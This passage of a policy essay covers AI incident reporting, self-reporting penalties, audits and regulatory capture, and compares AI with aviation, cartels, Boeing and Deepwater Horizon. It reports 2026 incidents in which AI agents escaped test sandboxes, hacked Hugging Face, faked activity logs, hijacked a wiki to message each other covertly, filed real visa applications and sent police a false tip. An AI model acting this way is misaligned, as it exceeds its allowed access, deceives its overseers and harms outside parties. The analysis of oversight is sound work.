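Arbel, a law professor, proposes rewards that don't depend on liability. He would give developers a tax credit for safety research and customers a tax credit for buying certified AI services, perhaps 10 percent of the price. Developers with good safety records would get priority for government contracts. He models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded American drug companies for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of treatments were approved after it passed.

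Arbel acknowledges that frontier developers don't lack money, but he argues that a credit would influence how a research director assigns the next team of engineers or the next batch of chips. But much research makes a model both safer and more useful, so a company could claim the credit for work it had already planned. With a 25 percent credit, a developer that relabeled $400 million of existing research as safety work would receive $100 million without changing its research. Arbel thinks developers would not bother with elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, and he would add audits. Relabeling doesn't require an elaborate scheme, however, so the auditors would have to judge what the company would have done without the credit.

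He also suggests public honors, such as a presidential medal for safety research. He cites a federal program that recognizes workplaces with good safety management. Their injury rates are about half the industry average, but the program admits workplaces that are already safe, so that figure does not show that recognition makes them safer. Responsible Care had the opposite problem because it attracted heavier polluters. In both cases, differences between members and nonmembers reflect who joined more than the effect of joining.

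Arbel argues that rewards have little downside because they leave every other policy open. Rewards don't legally rule out other policies, but they may make a stricter law less likely to pass, as Fleckinger and Glachant found for voluntary improvements. If tax credits visibly increased safety research, legislators might see less need for binding rules, even if the companies that took the most risks had never applied for the credit.

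## How regulators learn about unsafe conduct

Fines, escalating sanctions and rewards all depend on someone finding out what a developer did. Outsiders rarely see what happens inside a developer's test environments, so regulators rely heavily on developers to tell them. A developer that expects a heavy penalty has a reason to keep quiet. But if the law forgives every company that comes forward, developers have less reason to prevent incidents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents, several of them months after they happened, though the law mostly did not require disclosure.

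### What a company should pay when it reports itself

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a way around this conflict in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company that reports its own violation should pay no more than the expected penalty for staying silent. If F is the fine for a violation that the regulator discovers by itself, and p is the chance of discovery, the reporter's penalty R should satisfy

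R ≤ p × F.

If the fine for a violation is $100 million and the chance of detection is 20 percent, a company that stays silent loses $20 million on average. It will therefore report itself if the fine for self-reported violations is $20 million or slightly less. The lower fine still deters violations, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to lose about $20 million whether or not it later confesses. A violation worth $18 million, for example, would remain unprofitable. The regulator now hears about all violations instead of one in five, without paying for an investigation to find each one.

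Full immunity would undo this result, since a company could commit the $18 million violation, report it and keep the money. It would also weaken precautions against accidents. A developer that can prevent a breach by spending $10 million on containment will do so if a breach costs it $20 million, but not if it can avoid that cost by reporting the breach.

A company that reports early can also begin repairing the damage at once, while hidden damage continues until somebody finds it. If a developer's agents have stolen passwords, for example, the owners won't know to change them until someone reports the theft. Robert Innes analyzed this benefit in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999).

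The rule is harder to apply when some incidents are easier to hide than others. Suppose the law charges each company that reports an incident $20 million, but a company thinks one of its incidents has only a 5 percent chance of being discovered. Staying silent costs it $5 million on average, so it doesn't report. The regulator would mostly receive reports of incidents it was likely to discover anyway.

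When the chance of detection is close to zero, fines deter very little even without the rule, so the rule has little deterrence to preserve. If the chance is 1 percent and the fine is $100 million, the regulator can charge a company that reports itself at most $1 million under the rule, and the $18 million violation is profitable whether or not the company confesses. The regulator would at least learn of the violation and could order repairs. To deter it as well, the legislature would have to raise the fine to about $2 billion, or the regulator would have to find enough other sources of information to bring the chance of detection back to around 20 percent. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, the regulator could charge a company that reports itself only $200,000 even if the chance of detection were 20 percent.

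Lawsuits and lost customers can also keep a company silent. Suppose these would cost it $30 million if the incident became public. Staying silent then costs an average of 0.2 × ($100 million + $30 million), or $26 million. A public report costs $30 million even if the regulator waives the fine, so the company stays silent. If the report is confidential, the company loses the $30 million only if the incident comes out some other way, which is the same risk it faces by staying silent, so it will again accept a fine of up to $20 million to report. But confidentiality can deprive the people who were harmed, and the customers who might be next, of information they need.

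### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

Aviation has the best-known confidential reporting system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

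The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their errors. Many distrusted a system run by the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. Staff at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System remove the reporter's name and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report as evidence against the person who wrote it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

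The FAA can still learn of the same violation from another source, such as radar. It may then record the violation but will waive the penalty if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified. The pilot must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years.

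These limits agree fairly well with Kaplow and Shavell's rule. Investigators will examine a crash whether or not the pilot reports it, so reducing the penalty for reporting would yield little information. A near miss may leave no trace outside the cockpit, so the FAA has to offer a large reduction to hear about it. Pilots also have a strong reason to avoid accidents even when penalties are waived, because they are on board. An AI developer whose model attacks another company does not share the victim's danger, so regulators should be more cautious about offering it immunity.

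Airlines have a separate voluntary disclosure program with the FAA, under which an airline that reports a violation and corrects it can avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. According to the agency, Southwest then flew those aircraft on another 1,451 flights before it finished the inspections, and six of the aircraft had cracks. Two FAA inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had allowed the flights. The agency proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008. An immunity program therefore needs officials to confirm that the company has stopped the unsafe practice.

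In 2015 the FAA extended its lenient approach to ordinary enforcement. Under its Compliance Philosophy, inspectors were to respond to honest mistakes, flawed procedures and gaps in training by agreeing on a correction with the airline or pilot. They were to reserve formal penalties for reckless or intentional violations and for people who would not cooperate. The FAA expected companies to share more information if they did not fear punishment for every error.

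The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the policy in *Aviation Safety* (2020). It found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the change improved safety or compliance, and had not made any office responsible for overseeing it as a whole, so five years of experience had produced little evidence about whether the policy worked. A regulator that adopts a similar policy for AI should decide at the start what it will measure, such as how often companies repeat faults they promised to correct.

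### Why cartel members confess

Cartel law seems to deter price-fixing even though it offers full immunity. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has guaranteed that the first member of a cartel to confess will escape prosecution if no investigation is already under way. The other members face fines and their executives face prison, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The department received more than one application a month under this policy, up from about one a year under an older policy that left more to prosecutors' discretion.

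Nathan Miller studied the effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using all the department's cartel cases over 20 years. The number of cartels discovered rose soon after the change and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller estimated that the policy raised the detection rate by 62 percent and reduced cartel formation by 59 percent. Since nobody can count undiscovered cartels, these figures depend on his model of how cartels form and break up.

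A developer whose model escapes during an internal test has no co-conspirator who might report first, so an offer of immunity would not start the same race to confess. Sometimes another company does know about the incident. Anthropic, for example, ran some of its tests in environments supplied by an outside firm. A regulator could offer leniency only to the first of the two companies to report, although the testing firm might lose its client by reporting. Employees, auditors and victims are more common sources, and any of them can make it riskier for the developer to stay silent.

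### Who told whom in 2026

OpenAI had several chances to raise an alarm before agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious activity, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI reported the software's flaw to its maker the next day and resumed cyber tests on July 7.

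Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI detected other suspicious activity by its agents, and by July 20 it had linked its tests to the attack and told Hugging Face. It publicly disclosed its role on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

It is less clear when governments found out. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which gives no dates. A European Commission official said OpenAI had told the Commission before it told the public. However, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, as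 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission official was better placed to know than Benifei, though a regulator has an interest in seeming well informed.

The Australian case took much longer to become known. On June 18 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training records after the Hugging Face attack. It notified the government on September 10 by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September. OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 and said the company had learned that it was better to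 inform people "even with partial information."

Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August applications to 2025, but MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. Anthropic described the cause of only one case, in which a model could not load a practice government form, so it found and submitted the real one. Nobody processed the applications. Anthropic found the incidents in late September, told the department on October 8, and contacted the White House task force the next day.

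The same review found that another Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. A spam filter caught the tip before investigators read it.

| Case | When it happened | When the company recognized it | When it told the organization affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
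| Australian Medicare | June 18 | August | September 10 | Late September |
| State Department visas | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice the Medicare access, then between 10 and 40 days to report it. A legal deadline that runs from the day of discovery would have shortened only the time between noticing and reporting. It would also do nothing about a company that never searched its records. Similarly, KQED noted in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes, that the lack of disclosures from other developers did not mean they had had none. Meta later disclosed incidents.

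OpenAI's announcement seems to have led to other disclosures. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described intrusions into three organizations that the company had found by reviewing transcripts of its tests. Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews, then widened its own search to less serious cases and found the visa applications. At least until an outsider checks both, a company that searches this thoroughly looks worse than one that does not search.

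Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, these cases would justify different reductions in the penalty. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so they would probably have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. A confession that only confirms what investigators are about to discover deserves a small reduction. The State Department had apparently not realized that a machine had filled in its forms, and might never have found out. Anthropic's report was therefore more useful to the government and could have justified a much larger reduction, but no law imposed a penalty.

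OpenAI's candor has already exposed it to legal risk. In August it published a detailed account of the warning signs it had missed, which Axios covered under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November, California sued the company, accusing it of missing such signs. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report that helps engineers prevent the next incident can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew. Other developers' lawyers may now advise them to publish less.

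California could hardly ignore a serious attack just because the company described it well. A better compromise would let the state sue over the conduct but reduce the penalty if the company reported promptly and fully. The rule should be specific enough that a company can calculate the reduction before deciding whether to report.

### What developers must report

The reporting rules differ most in what counts as an incident.

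| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Stated penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or certain dangerous deception by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice adds fixed deadlines | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
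| White House task force demand | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | None |
| Federal incident practices | Loss of control over an agent, or a near miss | Voluntary | None |

California's duty did not cover the Hugging Face attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the state's emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. The attack injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

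When a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, California's law exempts the deception from reporting only if an evaluation was designed to elicit it. This exemption is narrower than KQED suggests in saying that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking ability, and the agents faked parts of their activity logs. California could have argued that this deception was reportable, but it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

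The law protects companies that report. Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, accepts incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidentially, and the statute exempts both from California's public records law. This reduces the reputational harm that can deter a company from reporting even when the fine is small. Officials can still pass reports on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, after considering any risk to trade secrets or security.

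In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office (European Commission, 2025, draft guideline). Signatories of the Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, a company must also analyze the cause and include relevant patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. It can submit the basic facts first and the analysis later.

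OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Over two months in the spring, the agents wrote about 18,000 posts there to communicate with one another. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything publicly. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay, as the European duty requires.

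The wiki case caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any fixed reporting deadline applied. PYMNTS reports OpenAI's view that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behavior. The dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models also affects the duty to report the Hugging Face attack, because an internal research model did most of the damage, though the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

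The demand from President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is broader than either law. On October 9, after hearing from Anthropic, its leaders told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with the authorities, and called the process "not optional." NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* calls this a new requirement. But the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, as Axios pointed out in a report summarized by TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

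Officials' next steps also suggest that no general federal duty to report existed. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on October 15, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a reporting system. Two days later its chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. He would have had little reason to consider it if the law already required companies to report. The demand is best understood as a political instruction. Companies may obey it because they fear what the government could do next or want its business.

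On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices with a more useful definition of an incident. According to Hoefer, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Developers can share information about both with the agencies.

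Under that definition, OpenAI would have had something to report by July 5, when it found that agents controlled an internal server, six days before they broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 20, a week after the attack ended. A 24-hour deadline would have given officials five days' warning, but they might well not have acted on it. The OpenAI leaders responsible for security incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' communications, and a regulator with less information might not have grasped it from a brief report. A duty to report the unauthorized internet access that staff saw in late May would have given officials about six weeks, enough time for an expert to ask questions.

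Near-miss reporting can also produce more reports than a regulator can review. If companies had to report every failed attempt by an agent to reach a blocked website, a small staff would miss the important cases. Aviation regulators deal with this by sending minor reports to analysts at NASA, who look for patterns, while the FAA investigates accidents and serious violations. An AI regulator could similarly require prompt notice when an agent gets past a security control and accept periodic summaries of unsuccessful attempts.

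### Auditors who do not depend on the company

Audits could reveal incidents that a developer missed or concealed. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers, but California's SB 53 does not. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits. Mission Local quotes several supporters of the bill who think those audits might have helped prevent the 2026 incidents.

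Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat on who hires environmental auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state already required highly polluting plants to pay for a yearly audit, and each plant chose its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. Independent teams measured the same smokestacks and found that 59 percent did. Many auditors had invented readings just below the limit.

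The researchers changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. The random choice of plants makes this strong evidence, but the researchers made the main changes at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

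Auditors whom developers hire under the White House Accord will have the same conflict of interest as those in the old Gujarat system. California's new process for validating AI auditors could help if a state agency used the resulting list to assign an auditor to each developer and paid for the work with a levy on the industry. Repeating an auditor's measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organizations can test a frontier model, and two competent teams may reach different results. An agency could still ask a second team to search a sample of the transcripts the auditor had reviewed.

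When a company invites outsiders to review an incident, it can shape the inquiry by setting the terms, as it did in the reviews of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, they could study only June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, beginning on July 7. Both periods exclude the warning signs of May. Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its own incidents, providing transcripts from outside the period in question and allowing employees to share confidential information. METR initially had eight weeks, with an option to extend. But Anthropic could have refused any of these terms, and the next developer may refuse them.

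### Employees and compulsory questions

People who work at a company often know about a problem before any auditor arrives, as did the engineers who reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees' share was 41 percent in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. This gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, though other differences between the industries could explain some of it.

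SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law. It covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Staff at an outside testing firm may not qualify for SB 53's protection either.

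高 reports that the EU AI Office has a separate confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, and that anyone may file a complaint about a suspected violation. These channels make concealment riskier. If whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from 1 percent to 20 percent, a regulator that fines companies $100 million for concealed violations could charge those that self-report up to $20 million, instead of $1 million, and still expect them to come forward.

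A regulator with a specific suspicion can also compel answers. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of several leading AI companies in 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The commission can ask a court to enforce such demands. Its inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so it could compare what a developer told customers about its test environments with what the company's engineers wrote to one another. However, it generally cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind. It would first need an order against the company, like the one Facebook broke.

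Members of Congress have so far relied on letters, which a company can answer selectively. In August they asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The Office of Rep. Casar repeated the question in a follow-up letter because Anthropic's reply had not addressed it. A subpoena would be harder to evade, but investigators can obtain only records that exist. The federal incident practices advise, but do not require, developers to preserve evidence and keep logs that agents cannot tamper with.

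## How close cooperation can weaken oversight

Regulators depend on frontier developers for incident reports, test results and access to models, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the companies they police. Ayres and Braithwaite, who devised the enforcement pyramid, warned that repeated meetings and officials' discretion to forgive help officials and managers learn to cooperate, but also give a company its best chance of winning the officials over.

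Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the regulated industry's interests at the public's expense. A bad decision does not prove capture, because the agency may have lacked expertise, money or legal authority. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for evidence that the industry pushed policy away from the public interest. The diagnosis matters because a larger budget helps with a shortage of engineers but does not stop managers from overruling them.

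### How officials come to favor an industry

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) traces political pressure to unequal stakes. Suppose a safety rule would cost one developer $100 million and spare each of 100 million people $2 of expected harm. The rule's benefits are twice its cost, but the developer will hire lobbyists to stop it, and hardly anyone will spend time defending a $2 benefit. Legislators, who control the agency's budget, then hear mostly from the developer.

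A developer also controls much of what the agency knows. Officials who rely on the developer's own tests learn mostly about the dangers it looked for and chose to report. If access to its models is voluntary, the developer can stop inviting evaluators it finds too critical, which gives them a reason to be gentle.

Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without being pressured. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He argues that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis were inclined to accept bankers' views because they identified with bankers, respected their status and knew them socially. Cultural capture is hard to prove because the officials sincerely hold the views they have absorbed.

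The prospect of a job in the industry has mixed effects on how strictly officials regulate. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who later joined private firms had mostly won tougher results against companies than their colleagues had. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning cases, whereas an examiner may find it easier to please one by granting its patents. An official who tests AI models could try to impress a developer with rigorous work or please it with leniency.

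Sometimes the law creates the conflict by requiring one agency both to promote an industry and to police it. Promotion tends to look like the more successful half of the job because officials can count the investment they attract but not the accidents they prevent.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aircraft certification relies on cooperation more than most regulation does, because the FAA appoints some of a manufacturer's engineers to check its designs on the agency's behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS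 to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Oversight failed most clearly on March 30, 2016, when Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft, and within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the manual. The FAA's pilot-training group agreed without knowing about the redesign. The FAA office that supervised Boeing did not know either, because it had delegated the review of MCAS to Boeing, and Boeing did not notify it. FAA test pilots knew because the redesign affected their flight tests, but they did not tell other offices.

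That decision resulted more from concealment and poor communication than from officials favoring Boeing, but delegation made concealment easier. A Boeing engineer who represented the FAA had raised doubts about MCAS inside the company, and no rule required the engineer to tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered reported "undue pressure." The supervising office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for 1,500 representatives, which was too few to check their work. The FAA did have the legal authority to take back any task or withhold its certificate.

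Two other decisions are better evidence of capture, because FAA managers had the facts. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected that the MAX's design did not adequately protect its rudder cables from fragments of a broken engine. Managers accepted the design anyway. In February 2019, FAA engineers refused to let Boeing remove lightning protection from the wings of its 787. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without that protection. It appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later.

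Investigations led by both parties found evidence that Boeing had undue influence over the FAA. The House committee concluded that the FAA suffered from regulatory capture, though Democratic staff wrote its report and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan" (Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*). The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced tests of pilots' reactions that the FAA ran after the crashes. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that officials had followed established procedures, but that weak guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS (AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*). The same audit found that Boeing's system did not make the FAA's representatives independent enough (Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit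 of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*).

The FAA's penalties did little to counter this influence. In 2015 the agency settled 13 investigations of Boeing for $12 million, plus up to $24 million more if the company broke its promises. Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion. Three years after the second crash, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the House Democrats who had led the investigation of the MAX, still complained that the FAA was reluctant to consider civil enforcement against Boeing.

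Federal prosecutors imposed a larger penalty but never took the company to trial. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's pilot-training group. The department deferred prosecution for three years on the condition that Boeing pay $2.5 billion and improve its compliance program. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal fine, and most of the rest went to airlines as compensation. A jury acquitted the one Boeing employee whom prosecutors charged.

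On January 5, 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had not installed the bolts meant to hold it in place, according to American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase* (2025). That May the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance program. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department dropped the case in return for fines, compensation and safety spending worth about $1.1 billion. The judge allowed this in November, though he disagreed that it served the public interest. A deferred prosecution is supposed to work as a background threat, but other companies could learn from this case that prosecutors may renegotiate even after they find a breach.

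The FAA's response to the door-plug accident affected Boeing's business more directly. It capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing was building far fewer at first, so the cap did not limit production until its factories recovered (Fortune (2025)). But if Boeing could then have built four more a month and earned $50 million from each, the cap would have cost it $200 million in sales every month, far more than the 2015 settlement. After inspecting the production lines, the FAA allowed 42 a month in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026 (The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*). By October 2026 Boeing was still struggling to build 47 a month reliably (CAPA - Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026)). The cap gave the FAA a sanction stronger than a small fine but less severe than grounding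 the aircraft, and it made Boeing's growth depend on the quality of its work.

The agency was also careful in restoring some of Boeing's delegated powers. It had stopped the company from issuing the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks, and the agency compared its findings from each. Quality was similar, so it returned the task to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA (2026)). But Boeing knew it was being tested, so the result does not show how it will behave when officials pay less attention.

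### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) sold leases for offshore drilling in American waters, collected billions of dollars a year from the oil companies, and regulated their safety. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. A presidential commission concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that the revenue gave MMS a built-in incentive to promote drilling, which conflicted with its duty to keep drilling safe.

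The commission criticized a decision MMS made four days before the explosion. BP wanted to leave the well temporarily and asked to set a cement plug more than 3,000 feet below the seabed, although the rules normally required one within 1,000 feet. MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes. BP planned to replace heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater before setting the plug, which would remove weight that held back the oil and gas. MMS did not fully assess the risks of this. Its rules also did not require a negative pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether anything leaks in. The rig's crew ran one anyway but misread the result.

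The approval looks more like ignorance than favoritism. The commission found that MMS had not given its staff the training or guidance to judge the procedure, and that the regulations were too narrow. MMS had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, but it had enough legal authority to refuse the request and to write better rules.

But this ignorance had political causes. In 1991 MMS proposed that companies adopt formal safety management plans. The industry preferred a voluntary program, and the agency issued no binding rule until after the explosion. In 2003 the White House resisted an attempt to make companies report more early signs of danger. Officials who valued the industry's revenue had little reason to give MMS the staff and rules that might slow drilling.

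Some inspectors were also personally close to the industry. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company, and had recorded no violations. He did not work in the district that oversaw BP's well, so his conduct cannot explain the approval.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, knew much more about the bank's problems. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. It failed on March 10, 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion.

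When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Examiners had seen weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. The decisive failure to escalate began in August 2022, when supervisors started to draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to correct faults, instead of a formal order. They had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

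The Federal Reserve had the legal power to do more, and its examiners had enough expertise to find many of the problems. It was harder for them to act because their superiors had made cooperation a policy, not because the bank had won them over. Congress relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve relaxed them further in 2019. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

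There are reasons to be cautious about this account. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, was judging his own institution and partly blamed the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the criticism. The number of supervisors also fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the industry's assets grew by 37 percent. SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the regional Federal Reserve bank that supervised SVB, but such directors have no role in supervision, and the review did not report that he interfered.

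### Norway's cooperative regime

Norway's offshore regulator works mainly through dialogue. The law sets safety goals, companies choose how to meet them, and officials audit the companies' management. Since the *Alexander L. Kielland* platform capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people, no accident on a Norwegian installation has killed nearly as many. Luck may have helped. In 2004, gas escaped from the seabed beneath the Snorre A platform and could have destroyed the platform if the gas had caught fire.

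The regime differs from the one at MMS in ways that limit capture. Unions meet regularly with companies and officials to discuss safety, and elected worker representatives can halt dangerous work. The workers have a strong interest in catching a company's mistakes because they live on the platforms. In 2004 the government also separated the safety regulator from the directorate that manages the country's oil resources.

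Even so, Norway's auditor general criticized the regulator in January 2019 for relying too much on trust. The regulator often failed to check whether companies had corrected the faults it found, and it used its strongest powers too little when dialogue did not work. For example, serious faults persisted on Goliat, an Arctic platform, despite repeated audits. SVB's supervisors also found problems but did too little to make sure the bank fixed them.

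Norway's record suggests that dialogue need not lead to disaster if other people can act when officials are slow. Engineers at an AI developer have no comparable right to stop a dangerous test, and the test puts them in much less personal danger than a gas leak puts an oil worker.

### Remedies and their limits

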